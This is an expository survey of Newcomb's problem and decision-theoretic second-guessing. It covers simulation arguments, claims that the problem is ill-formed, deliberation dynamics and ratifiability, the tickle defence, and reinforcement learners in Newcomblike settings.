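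Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, argued that a reliable predictor would need a model so detailed that it amounted to a second copy of the person, because the person could base the choice on anything, such as whether the name of an obscure childhood friend has an even number of letters. Aaronson called the task of predicting the choice "you-complete". Someone deliberating about the boxes could then be either the person or the copy. If they are the copy, their decision causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, with no influence running backwards in time. Aaronson reached this idea around 2002, published it on his blog in 2006, and later learned that Neal had independently proposed something similar. Lewis had described prediction by replica in 1979, but did not consider that the person choosing might be the replica.

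Neal (2026) works out what CDT recommends when the predictor runs one simulation and the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulated or the real participant. The table shows how much each act adds to the real participant's winnings.

| | If the agent is real | If the agent is simulated | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 | $500,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |

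A CDT agent therefore takes one box. The other copy's choice adds the same amount to the winnings whichever act this agent picks, so neither that choice nor the predictor's accuracy affects the comparison, and the agent has nothing to second-guess. One-boxing comes out ahead whenever the chance of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001, so even odds are far more than enough.

The calculation assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after it has its answer, so a simulated agent will never spend anything. If the agent would not care about the real participant's winnings if it learned that it was simulated, only the case in which it is real matters, and CDT recommends taking both boxes as usual. Neal finds such indifference bizarre, because the two copies have almost the same thoughts and neither is ever sure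 which one it is. He adds that an agent who cares only about the exact individual it is now would have no reason to care about its own future self either. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that makes a similar argument for one-boxing, concedes that the theory may fail at this assumption, but suggests that a designer would want to build an agent that cares about the real one's winnings.

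At even odds, one-boxing wins if the simulated agent values each dollar that goes to the real one at more than a tenth of a cent. But CDT by itself doesn't require even this small concern for the real agent, because it only covers how an agent should pursue the goals it has. An agent whose only goal is to have money itself could follow CDT perfectly and take both boxes.

Some commenters on the forum post objected that CDT cannot allow a choice to affect an earlier forecast. In this setup, however, each effect comes after its cause. The predictor scans the participant and runs the simulation, the simulated participant chooses, the predictor fills the box, and then the real participant chooses. An agent can reason causally without knowing its place in this sequence. A reply in the same discussion compares the agent to someone who knows they descend from a famous person but not whether they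 are a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

The argument becomes less tidy if the predictor runs several simulations. Neal considers a predictor that runs three and follows the majority. An agent in this situation has a ¼ chance of being real. If it is simulated, its choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree. If every copy takes one box with probability *p*, one-boxing does better than two-boxing by:

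¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000

If an agent is certain that the other copies will one-box, *p* = 1 and the formula gives −$250. The agent should then take both boxes, because its own vote will not change the majority. Neal finds that the copies reach a stable balance when each one-boxes with a probability of about 0.99983, which earns the real participant about eight cents more than always one-boxing. He takes this as evidence against treating the real and simulated participants as a single agent that must make a single choice.

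Neal's formula has a second stable answer, in which the real participant gets only $1,000. If the copies are certain that they will all take both boxes (*p* = 0), the formula again gives −$250, so none of them has a reason to switch. The copies move away from this outcome if they start out believing that each of the others has more than about a 1 in 6,000 chance of one-boxing. Even so, a CDT agent facing several simulations has to form a view about what its copies will do, which it could ignore when there was only one simulation.

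Neal restricts the argument to predictors with accuracy close to 1, such as 0.9999, which he thinks only a simulation of the participant's thoughts could achieve. He recommends taking both boxes if the predictor relies on statistical patterns, because it then creates no second copy of the participant. He also assumes that a detailed enough simulation would be conscious. People who believe that a simulation would have no experiences can conclude from having experiences that they are real, and that they should treat the forecast like a statistical one.

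Nobody knows whether such a simulation of a person is possible. Quantum mechanics rules out an exact copy, but a coarser one might be good enough. Neal notes that a predictor could easily duplicate an artificial intelligence running on an ordinary digital computer, though he treats that as different from the standard problem.

If simulation is the only way to predict with near-perfect accuracy, people who would one-box only when the predictor is near-perfect can do so while following CDT, so their intuition doesn't favor EDT. But Neal acknowledges that the simulation scenario may break the rules of the problem, because the participant is supposed to know that the boxes are already full or empty, and an agent that might be the simulation doesn't know this. He concludes that anyone who insists on this rule should deny that a Newcomb problem with a near-perfect predictor is possible.

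## Does the regress show that the problem is ill-formed?

Some philosophers blame Newcomb's problem itself for the endless second-guessing. The literature calls them "no-boxers" because they think neither choice is right. *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* (Maitzen and Wilson 2003) goes furthest, arguing that nobody can understand the problem because a full description of it would be infinitely long. This alleged regress does not depend on how the agent reasons. If it exists, it affects every version of the problem, regardless of the predictor's accuracy and the amounts in the boxes.

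### The phrase that never ends

Maitzen and Wilson ask what the agent believes when it faces the choice. They consider three sets of circumstances:

- **C1:** The agent has no belief about whether the contents of the opaque box depend on a forecast.
- **C2:** The agent believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take.
- **C3:** The agent believes that the predictor has forecast two-boxing.

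In C1 the agent has no reason to leave $1,000 behind, so it should obviously take both boxes. C3 is just as easy, because the agent thinks the opaque box is empty. Newcomb's problem is supposed to be harder than these cases, so only C2 remains.

But C2 ends with the phrase "how many boxes it will take", and Maitzen and Wilson ask in which circumstances the agent will take them. These must be circumstances in which the agent believes that the predictor has forecast how many boxes it will take, since there is no Newcomb problem in C1. That description ends with the same phrase, so the question arises again. Maitzen and Wilson see only one way to stop the regress: let the phrase mean "two boxes". This turns C2 into C3 and makes two-boxing trivially correct. Otherwise the description is infinitely long, and no human being can understand it.

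They find a similar regress in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. On their account, a rational player cooperates only if she believes that the other player will. Her payoff then depends on whether the other player believes that she believes that the other player believes, and so on. The repeated game avoids this regress because a player using tit for tat cooperates in the first round, whatever she expects from her opponent.

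One of the three objections Maitzen and Wilson answer is that the problem needs no forecast, only conditional probabilities: the opaque box is probably full given one-boxing and probably empty given two-boxing. They reply that a probability conditional on one-boxing is undefined if one-boxing has zero probability. A rational agent gives one-boxing zero probability unless it already accepts the conditional probabilities, and it can accept them only if they are defined.

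Another objection is that game theory is circular too, since it calls a player rational if she chooses the best strategy on the assumption that the other player is rational. Maitzen and Wilson answer that this definition could not teach anyone what "rational" means. A final objection is that people can understand the idea of a God who foreknows their actions, although believing in one leads to a similar regress. Maitzen and Wilson doubt that people understand it.

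### Why a finite description is enough

The argument goes wrong in the step from C2 to C3. The phrase "how many boxes the agent will take" can refer to a number without meaning that number. If a teacher seals the answer to a sum in an envelope, a pupil who hasn't done the sum can believe the envelope contains the right answer without believing it contains "48". In the same way, the agent can believe the predictor has forecast its choice without believing the forecast was two-boxing, even if the agent will take both boxes.

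The question "in which circumstances?" also has a short answer. The predictor forecasts what a certain person will do at a certain table at noon on Tuesday, which identifies the event without listing everything the person will believe at the time. Many ordinary forecasts would be incomprehensible if they needed such a list. For example, a pollster may forecast how many people will vote, and the voters may know about the forecast. Asking "vote in which circumstances?" starts the same regress, yet people understand the forecast and can check it by counting the votes.

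Even a description that has to refer to itself can be finite. Take this instruction:

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

An instruction can be written so that anyone who follows it writes out the whole instruction. Programmers use the same trick to write programs that print their own source code. An agent program and a predictor program that call each other forever take only a few lines to write. Versions with a stopping rule finish running, which is good evidence that mutual prediction is coherent.

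Maitzen and Wilson come close to conceding the point in a note. They accept that a short statement about the prisoner's dilemma, together with the other rules of the game, implies their endless statement. But a short statement, such as "every whole number has a successor", can have endlessly many consequences and still be easy to understand.

Their reply about game theory treats a circular definition as useless, but game theorists use the circle as a condition that the players' strategies must satisfy together. Suppose each of two players does best by naming half of the other's number plus 3:

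*a* = *b*/2 + 3 and *b* = *a*/2 + 3

Each equation refers to the other unknown, and the only solution is that both players name 6, which is a Nash equilibrium. Not every circular equation has exactly one solution, since *x* = *x* + 1 has none and every number solves *x* = *x*. One has to look for solutions to find out whether a circular problem is well-formed.

In Newcomb's problem, the forecast can match the choice in two ways: the predictor forecasts one-boxing and the agent takes one box, or the predictor forecasts two-boxing and the agent takes both. Both are possible, so the story is consistent, though this doesn't settle which choice is rational. The circularity in the conditional probabilities has solutions too, since an agent can consistently accept the probabilities and give one-boxing some chance, perhaps after watching other people play.

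### A game against oneself

Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, agrees that the problem is faulty but rejects Maitzen and Wilson's explanation. They compared the problem to the Liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one view only seems to mean something. Slezak replies that the Liar is paradoxical because it is meaningful and appears to be both true and false. He thinks Newcomb's problem is equally intelligible and has the same structure.

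Slezak starts from the resemblance to a prisoner's dilemma between exact duplicates. On his view, the agent in Newcomb's problem is playing against itself, and the predictor acts as a mirror. When the agent tries to work out the predictor's move, it has to work out its own. Slezak puts the result as a short derivation:

1. I choose the opposite of what the predictor forecasts.
2. The predictor forecasts whatever I choose.
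3. So I choose the opposite of whatever I choose.

Nobody can do this, so Slezak concludes that there is no right choice. But line 1 describes an agent bent on defying the forecast, like the inverter. Newcomb's agent only wants money, so line 1 is not part of Newcomb's problem. Line 2 is too strong, since Slezak's own predictor is right only 95% of the time.

Slezak (1998) noted earlier, in *Rational Decision Theory*, that self-reference leads to paradox only when combined with negation. For example, "This sentence is true" refers to itself without contradiction. If line 1 were "I choose one box", Newcomb's problem would contain no contradiction either.

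The earlier paper also describes a variant in which the predictor puts a million dollars in box X if it expects the agent to take box Y, and in box Y if it expects the agent to take box X. An agent leaning towards X concludes that the money is in Y, then that the predictor foresaw the switch and put the money in X, and so on without end. Slezak thinks this variant shows the logic of the original problem without its distractions. However, it reverses an essential feature of the original, because the agent now wins only if the prediction is wrong. In the original, an agent can win a million dollars by doing what the predictor expected.

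Even the variant is logically possible. The agent takes X and gets nothing, because the predictor foresaw this and put the money in Y. The agent has no reliable way to win, but neither does someone playing chess against a much stronger opponent.

Slezak also proposes a laboratory version. Electrodes on the scalp would detect the readiness potential, a change in the brain's electrical activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. A computer would use this signal to forecast the choice and fill the opaque box or leave it empty before the person consciously decided. In *Realizing Newcomb's Problem* (2013), he says such an experiment would be easy to carry out and would convincingly support his analysis.

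The problem seems to be well-formed, because if electrodes and a computer can present a person with the choice, the choice can't be logically impossible. The setup is difficult in practice because researchers usually find the readiness potential by averaging over many movements, and a single recording might not show which choice is coming. If the early brain activity is already part of the decision, the decision causes the computer to fill the box. CDT would then recommend one-boxing, so this would no longer be the standard problem.

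Experimenters have tried something similar by tracking participants' mouse movements during the explanation of the task and during the decision. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports that they predicted the decision in advance with 73% accuracy. Nothing about such a predictor is paradoxical, and if its accuracy holds on average across the two choices, it is well above the 50.05% at which EDT begins to favour one box.

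### Conflicting demands and unbelievable situations

Graham Priest's *Rational Dilemmas* (2002) locates the contradiction in rationality. Priest accepts both standard arguments, so he concludes that the agent ought to take one box and ought to take both, and violates a rational requirement whatever it does. Burgess's *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence* defends the problem against Priest, Slezak, and Maitzen and Wilson. Burgess objects that "if I take one box I will be rich" assumes the predictor examined a one-boxer, while "if I take both I will be poor" assumes it examined a two-boxer. The agent has only one past, so Burgess thinks it should not rely on both statements at once.

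One-boxers can answer that the agent doesn't know which past it has, and that its choice is evidence about which one it is, so Burgess's objection is unlikely to persuade anyone who accepts EDT. Priest's conclusion depends on both principles being binding, and most people on either side of the debate reject one of them. Even if Priest is right, the inconsistency is in the demands of rationality, and someone could still set out the boxes and ask a person to choose.

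Roy Sorensen's 1987 paper on "anti-expertise" discusses situations where whatever a person believes or chooses turns out to be wrong. Raleigh's *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma* illustrates the idea with a device that makes people believe their brains are in a certain state exactly when their brains are not in that state. Someone who trusts the device and finds that she does not believe her brain is in the state must infer that it is. Once she believes this, she must infer that it is not.

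Sorensen's solution is that a rational person should refuse to believe that she is in such a situation, however strong the empirical evidence. He says the same about the man in Death in Damascus. Sorensen calls a proposition a "blindspot" for a person if it could be true but could not be true while she believed it. For example, it may be raining without my believing it, but I can't correctly believe that it is raining and that I don't believe it is.

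This claim is weaker than saying the situation is impossible, since a blindspot may be true. Raleigh argues that refusing to believe the evidence won't always work. If someone considers the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where the state includes whatever she believes about that thought, she can deduce that her position is unstable without relying on any evidence she could reject. In any case, the standard Newcomb problem doesn't have this instability, because CDT and EDT each settle on a choice.

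### Reasons that refer to the choice

Another response keeps the problem but restricts the reasoning. Gaifman (1999) develops it in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice* through a puzzle called the Irrational Man. Adam can take one box containing $10 or two such boxes. Mr Z, who is trustworthy and reasons perfectly, promises him a $100 bonus if he acts irrationally.

Taking one box looks irrational, so Adam considers doing it for the bonus. But giving up $10 to gain $100 is rational, so he wouldn't get the bonus. Taking both boxes might then seem irrational, but if he expects that to earn him $100, it is rational too. Either act becomes rational if he chooses it to get the bonus, so he can't get the bonus that way.

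Gaifman answers that Adam should leave the offer out of his deliberation and take $20. Adam may notice that taking $10 would now be irrational and so would seem to earn the bonus, but that thought brings the offer back in and restarts the loop. The offer is meaningful in itself, since Adam would get the bonus if he took $10 on a whim, thinking it the worse choice, but he can't use the offer as a reason for his choice.

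The same holds when there is no contradiction. Suppose Mr Z offers a $100 bonus for acting rationally. Adam takes both boxes and gets the bonus, but the bonus gives him no extra reason to take the $10 in the second box. If opening that box cost $11, he should leave it, because paying $11 for $10 would be irrational and would lose him the bonus.

Gaifman generalises this as the principle of *acyclicity*: an agent's reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options, but not essentially to its own act of choosing. He makes an exception for signalling, as when someone meets a friend at the airport partly so that the friend will know she chose to come.

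The principle also handles an adviser whose predictions include the agent's response to her advice. Suppose Eve follows any adviser who has been right at least 80% of the time over five or more predictions, and otherwise follows her heart, which tells her to lend a friend money. Cassandra, who has been right seven times out of eight, advises her not to lend but predicts that she will. If Eve refuses, Cassandra's record falls to seven out of nine, or 78%, so Eve should have followed her heart. If Eve lends, the record rises to eight out of nine, or 89%, so she should have taken the advice. Gaifman replies that Eve can't use her choice to assess Cassandra while relying on Cassandra to make it, so she should ignore the prediction about herself and refuse the loan.

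Gaifman first removes the predictor from Newcomb's problem because he thinks it adds an obvious but unnecessary cycle. He replaces the forecast with a past event that many trials have shown to match people's choices. The standard arguments still conflict, so self-reference can't be the cause.

Acyclicity does not settle this conflict by itself. It requires the agent to treat its choice as statistically independent of anything that the choice has no bearing on. If the choice has no bearing on the contents of the opaque box, the argument for one-boxing is cyclic and the agent should take both boxes. Gaifman thinks an agent can't keep believing that its choice has no bearing on the contents as evidence accumulates that people who take one box get rich, since anyone can take one box. He concludes that the agent should treat the contents as something its choice bears on, even though they are already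 settled, and take one box. He writes that "in the tug of war between causality and agency, agency wins". He predicts that if people could play the game repeatedly, even Lewis would soon switch to one-boxing.

Two-boxers will reject this last step, because they think a choice is relevant only to what it can cause. Gaifman also needs to explain why his reasoning wouldn't lead the man in Nozick's gene case to choose baseball.

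Gaifman is more cautious about the prisoner's dilemma. A player might reason that her twin thinks as she does, so he will cooperate if she does, and she should therefore cooperate. Gaifman calls this reasoning cyclic and points out that continuing it undermines it, because if the twin will cooperate, she does better by defecting. He adds that similarity doesn't establish a correlation. If people toss two identical coins in separate rooms, the result of one toss is no evidence about the other. Lewis's cut-off of 0.5005 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.001, but Gaifman thinks even this would need very strong evidence.

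### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Acyclicity implies that an agent should not estimate how likely it is to choose each option while still deciding. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already defended this view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". If he is right, second-guessing never starts, because the step from "I will take one box" to "the predictor foresaw that, so the box is full" requires the agent to predict its choice before it has finished choosing.

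Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes the weak thesis that a deliberating agent must regard each option as a serious possibility from the strong thesis that the agent should not assign any probability to choosing a particular option.

Levi argues for the strong thesis with a bet. Suppose an agent prefers one-boxing, and someone offers it a bet that pays $100 if it takes one box. The agent can accept the bet and then take one box, so it gains by paying any price below $100. If its betting odds measure its beliefs, it must be certain that it will take one box. By the weak thesis, two-boxing is then no longer an option, so a theory of rational choice has nothing left to rule out. Levi concludes that an agent can't use probabilities for its own choices to work out the value of its options without making the theory empty, though he does not say that these probabilities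 are contradictory.

Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, disagrees. He argues that an agent might be willing to accept the bet and take one box as a package, but unwilling to accept the bet alone because it doubts that it would then take one box. Levi answers that the agent controls both parts of the package, which leaves no room for doubt. This seems true of an ideal agent but not of most people, who sometimes doubt that they will do what they now think best.

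Rabinowicz also argues that the thesis would matter less to decision theory than its supporters suppose. EDT needs the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, but an agent could have this without assigning a probability to one-boxing itself. This gives another answer to Maitzen and Wilson's circle. The dominance argument needs no probabilities, so the conflict between one-boxing and two-boxing would survive even if Levi were right.

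An agent can't always avoid having such a probability, however, because its other beliefs may determine one. Suppose it thinks that the opaque box is 99% likely to be full if it one-boxes and 1% likely if it two-boxes. Suppose it also thinks that it is 99% likely to one-box if the box is full and 1% likely if the box is empty. Let *p* be the probability that it one-boxes and *q* the probability that the box is full. Then:

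*q* = 0.99*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*) and *p* = 0.99*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)

The only solution is *p* = *q* = ½. Anyone who accepts Levi's strong thesis must therefore hold that the deliberating agent lacks some of these four beliefs.

Philosophers still disagree about Levi's thesis. *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016) rejects the main arguments for it and proposes several uses for probabilities of one's own choices. Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, defend a core of the thesis but trace some of the disagreement to different uses of words such as "credence". If Levi's critics are right, an agent may estimate what it will choose and revise that estimate as it deliberates.

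## Does second-guessing settle if the agent changes its mind gradually?

The looping programs described earlier switch fully between choices on every pass. A more cautious agent could assign a probability to each act, shift a little probability towards whichever act currently looks better, update its view of the forecast, and repeat. Philosophers call this *deliberation dynamics*, and Brian Skyrms began to model it in the early 1980s. Small steps stop the switching in many problems, but where the agent settles depends on how it evaluates its acts.

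### Jeffrey's test for a stable choice

The idea of a ratifiable choice comes from Richard Jeffrey, whose book *The Logic of Decision* is the standard statement of EDT. Newcomb's problem convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest EDT value is not always the right one, but he wanted to keep causal notions out of his theory, so he added a test in the second edition. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* summarizes the test as choosing for the person one expects to be once one has chosen. The agent discards every act that fails it, then takes the act with the highest expected value among the rest.

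Jeffrey left the test somewhat vague, and Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gave it a precise form. Let U(*B* given *A*) be the CDT value of act *B*, calculated with the beliefs the agent would have if it were sure of choosing *A*. Then:

*A* is ratifiable if U(*A* given *A*) ≥ U(*B* given *A*) for every alternative *B*

In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing passes, as the earlier calculation showed, so Jeffrey's second stage has nothing to compare it with.

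Other problems have several ratifiable acts or none. Skyrms describes a Nice Demon who rewards the agent for doing what the demon predicted, with a prize of 1 for one act and 2 for the other. Both acts are ratifiable, because if the agent is sure of doing one, switching to the other would pay nothing. A Mean Demon fines the agent 50 or 100 for doing what he predicted. Neither act is then ratifiable, so an agent that insists on a ratifiable act can't choose either.

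### Small steps in Newcomb's problem

Let *x* be the agent's current probability of one-boxing. If the predictor is 99% accurate for either choice, the chance *q* that the opaque box is full is:

*q* = 0.99*x* + 0.01(1 − *x*) = 0.01 + 0.98*x*

In Skyrms's simplest model, the probability of the better-looking act rises at a rate proportional to its lead in expected value. Under CDT, two-boxing always leads by $1,000, so the probability of one-boxing, *x*, falls steadily until it reaches zero.

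| Chance of one-boxing | Chance the box is full | CDT value of one box | CDT value of both boxes | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.892 | $892,000 | $893,000 | $892,100 |
| 0.6 | 0.598 | $598,000 | $599,000 | $598,400 |
| 0.3 | 0.304 | $304,000 | $305,000 | $304,700 |
| 0 | 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

Every step looks like an improvement when the agent takes it. Lowering *x* by 0.01 gains $10 if *q* stays fixed. The agent then lowers *q* by 0.0098, which reduces its expected winnings by $9,800. A CDT agent regards this drop as bad news about the box and doesn't count it as a cost of the step, since changing its mind cannot remove money from a sealed box. Smaller steps only slow the descent. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, notes that growing confidence in two-boxing never gives the agent a reason to think it would do better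 by choosing otherwise.

An EDT agent using the same model moves toward one-boxing instead. If it keeps believing that the box is 99% likely to be full given one-boxing and 1% likely given two-boxing, the expected payoff of one-boxing is $979,000 higher at every value of *x*, so *x* rises to 1. So far, gradual revision has led each theory to the same answer it would have given immediately.

Jeffrey later doubted that the agent in Newcomb's problem has anything to deliberate about. In the table, the chance of a full box given each act stays fixed while *x* moves, but the chance of each act given a full box changes. Jeffrey's chapter *Decision* treats this change as normal for a real decision, and objects that Newcomb's problem fixes both kinds of probability. As the sum at the end of the previous section showed, this fixes *x* too, so the agent discovers its choice instead of making it. The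 objection doesn't apply if the story specifies only the predictor's accuracy for each choice, which is all either standard argument needs.

### Death in Damascus

Gradual revision makes more difference where no act is ratifiable. Armendt quotes the best-known example, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him the next day. Death had been surprised to see him in Damascus because their appointment was in Aleppo. Death works from a book compiled weeks ahead from highly reliable predictions, and the man dies only if the book names the city he is in.

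Suppose the predictions are 99% accurate, and let *a* be the man's probability of going to Aleppo. The chance that Death will be in Aleppo is 0.01 + 0.98*a*. By CDT, the man's chances of survival are:

- In Aleppo: 0.99 − 0.98*a*
- In Damascus: 0.01 + 0.98*a*

If he always switches fully to whichever city looks better, he never stops switching. Suppose instead that on each pass he subtracts Damascus's figure from Aleppo's and adds a quarter of the result to *a*.

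| Pass | Chance of Aleppo, switching fully | Chance of Aleppo, small steps | Survival in Aleppo, small steps | Survival in Damascus, small steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 70.4% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 60.4% | 39.8% | 60.2% |
| 3 | 0% | 55.3% | 44.8% | 55.2% |
| 4 | 100% | 52.7% | 47.3% | 52.7% |

The small steps take him towards even odds, where neither city looks better, so he has no reason to shift further. If he added the whole difference each time, he would overshoot and swing between the cities for dozens of passes before settling. Armendt notes that continuous revision always settles in this problem, but revision in separate steps may settle only if the steps shrink over time.

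What should the man do once he gets there? The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that Skyrms sometimes treats the end state as nothing more than a set of beliefs about what one will do, with no inner coin toss to resolve it. Others have tried to say how the man should act:

- Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that rational people should not be able to foresee regretting their decisions. On his view, as Armendt reports it, a rational person is in the balanced state from the start, and acting from it amounts to performing a mixture of the two acts.
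- James Joyce holds that the man must use all the free information his deliberation provides before he acts. This takes him to the balance, where he may pick either city.
- Armendt thinks that CDT gives correct advice at every stage, relative to the man's beliefs at that stage. Thinking longer can be costly, and someone who sees the tie coming can just pick.

The three differ little in practice, and none of them helps the one-boxer. Newcomb's problem has no tie to break, and an agent that takes one box can foresee that, once it sees what was in the opaque box, it will wish it had taken the thousand as well.

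The man in Death in Damascus also fares badly at the balance point. At even odds, he calculates a 50% chance of survival in each city, because CDT holds Death's location fixed when it values each act. But he also believes that the book is 99% likely to name the city he goes to, so he expects to die with probability 99%. LessWrong's *Death in Damascus* presents an objection based on this mismatch, which Yudkowsky put to Joyce. As part of the same decision, the man is offered a $1 ticket that pays $11 if he survives. CDT values the payout at $5.50, so he buys the ticket, though his 1% chance of surviving makes it worth only 11 cents.

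He could do better by tossing a coin that the predictor could not foresee, which would give him a real 50% chance of escaping. Harper recommended this mixed strategy, which is ratifiable. But it fails in some versions of the story, where Death notices the coin and comes to whichever city the man is in.

### The tickle defence

EDT recommends one-boxing only because the agent's choice is evidence about what the opaque box contains. Jeffrey and Ellery Eells argued that an agent who knows itself well enough loses this evidence. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, illustrates this with an agent that feels a tickle in its little finger whenever the opaque box is full. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its choice gives it no further evidence about the contents.

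Real agents don't get such a tickle, but Eells thought that knowing their own beliefs and desires could take its place. Philosophers call this self-knowledge a "metatickle". Something about the agent must lead to both the forecast and the choice. If the agent is rational, this common cause can affect its choice only by affecting its beliefs and desires. An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has whatever evidence its choice would provide.

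The defence works well for Nozick's gene case. The man already knows how strongly scholarship attracts him, so choosing an academic career gives him no further evidence about the gene, and EDT lets him have the career he wants. But in Newcomb's problem, the same reasoning leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes.

How much evidence has to disappear? Let *d* be the chance that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the chance that it is full given two-boxing. With a 99% accurate predictor, *d* starts at 0.98. By EDT, one-boxing leads by:

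*d* × $1,000,000 − $1,000

So EDT switches to two-boxing only when *d* falls below 0.001.

Skyrms argued that deliberation may never reach two-boxing. He assumed that the agent comes to know its own attitudes fully only as it becomes certain what it will do, so that *d* shrinks to zero as *x* approaches 0 or 1. For example, let *d* = 3.92*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.98 when the agent is undecided. An undecided agent moves towards one-boxing until it is almost certain, when *d* drops below 0.001 and two-boxing begins to look better, which pushes the agent back. It comes to rest about 99.97% sure of one-boxing, and "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts", as Skyrms put it. It reaches two-boxing only if it started more than 99.97% sure of two-boxing.

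Huttegger replies that this agent has stopped thinking too soon. Its two acts have equal value at the resting point, but its choice is still evidence about the box, so it could learn more by reflecting further. In Huttegger's model, *d* keeps shrinking for as long as the agent reflects, however sure it is of its choice. The agent may at first become more inclined to one-box, but once *d* is small enough it becomes more inclined to two-box. Huttegger shows that under these assumptions the agent always ends up certain that it will two-box.

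His argument works only if the agent acts "with integrity", meaning that its choice depends only on its beliefs, its desires and a decision rule it endorses. If the predictor knows of a hidden influence that the agent can't discover by reflection, the choice may remain evidence of the prediction, and EDT may still recommend taking one box. With the usual prizes, reflection has to remove nearly all of this evidence for EDT to recommend taking both boxes.

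Lewis accepted that the defence works for a fully rational agent who knows its own mind, but he thought decision theory should also advise agents who don't. Huttegger answers that we should compare theories in their best versions. Neal's conditions raise a harder difficulty. Under them, nothing the agent learns while deliberating may change its estimate of how likely the forecast is to match its act, but the tickle defence requires such a change. Huttegger has probably shown what EDT recommends to an agent that knows itself as well as the predictor does, which is a different case from the standard problem.

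The defence also has trouble with a predictor that the agent believes is infallible. Such an agent gives zero probability to taking both boxes and finding the million. Skyrms argued that thinking alone should not raise a zero probability, because if it did, a bettor could get a bet on that outcome for nothing and later sell it back at a profit. He used the Nice Demon to prove that no coherent, continuous process of deliberation brings EDT and CDT into agreement from every starting point.

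The agreement is also fragile in other problems. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) applies Huttegger's model to a version where survival is worth 10 and fleeing to Aleppo subtracts 1. If Death is 99% accurate, a gradual CDT agent settles at about a 45% chance of fleeing. The EDT agent's choice depends on the chance that Death is in Aleppo if the agent flees, here 0.99, and the chance that Death is there if the agent stays, here 0.01. If the two chances move towards each other at the same speed, the agent ends up certain to stay when their sum is above 0.9 and certain to flee when it is below. Here the sum is 1, so the agent stays. Newcomb's problem isn't sensitive in this way because, once the agent's choice is no longer evidence about the box, two-boxing pays more whatever the agent believes is in it.

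If the tickle defence succeeds, then, it takes one-boxing away from the only one of the two theories that recommended it.

### Learning from repeated play

An agent can also change its behaviour gradually by playing the game many times. Gaifman predicted that repeated play would soon turn even Lewis into a one-boxer. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs that learn by trial and error, and finds that whether repeated play leads to one-boxing depends on what the player keeps track of.

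The usual theory of such programs assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the act. Bell and colleagues define a *Newcomblike decision process*, in which rewards and later situations can also depend directly on the agent's policy, the probabilities with which it chooses each act. One of their examples is a driverless car that randomly picks a careful or an aggressive style each day. If other drivers can't tell which style it has picked, careful driving may look clearly better. But if everyone knows such cars are always careful, people cut in front of them, and some of the advantage disappears.

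In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the transparent box holds 5. The predictor reads the agent's probability *x* of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with that probability. The average rewards are:

- For taking one box: 10*x*
- For taking both boxes: 10*x* + 5
- For the policy as a whole: *x* × 10*x* + (1 − *x*)(10*x* + 5) = 5 + 5*x*

The best policy is therefore to one-box every time, for an average of 10. But Bell and colleagues study *value-based* learners, which estimate the average reward of each act and come to favour the act with the higher estimate. At any fixed *x*, such a learner finds that two-boxing gives 5 more than one-boxing. If it settles at all, it settles on two-boxing every time and gets 5 a round.

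Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy settles, and it comes to choose the act with the highest estimate almost always, then it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. Under any other settled policy, it would eventually estimate that some act did better than one it was using, and it would change its policy. The theorem doesn't cover learners that stop experimenting. A learner that has stopped trying two boxes can keep one-boxing indefinitely, because it never finds out about the extra 5.

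Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy always exists if the environment responds smoothly to changes in the agent's policy. A learner may still be unable to reach it:

- **Death in Damascus:** The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner takes the best-looking act except for rare experiments, so it always strongly favours one city and can never settle on even odds. Since Death reads its current policy, it dies in nearly every round, even if it visits both cities equally often in the long run.
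- **An uneven version of Death in Damascus:** A "softmax" learner, whose probability of choosing an act rises smoothly with its estimate, can hold a mixed policy. In simulations it reliably found the best one, which is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, provided that it became more decisive slowly enough.
- **The Repellor Problem:** Bell and colleagues designed this problem with three acts so that the only ratifiable policy is to mix them equally, but a learner close to that policy tends to drift away from it. They prove that softmax learners almost surely never settle.
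- **Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors:** The opponent uses the learner's own probabilities, a win is worth 1 and a loss costs 10. In experiments, learners kept cycling between the three moves, and for one kind the cycles grew longer and longer. Bell and colleagues suspect that these learners never settle but have not proved it.

Even gradual learners can go on second-guessing forever. When they do settle in Newcomb's problem, they settle on the poorer choice unless they have stopped experimenting. Bell and colleagues note that earlier researchers studied learners that keep a score for each policy instead of each act. These learners end up with the policy that has the highest payoff among those they consider.

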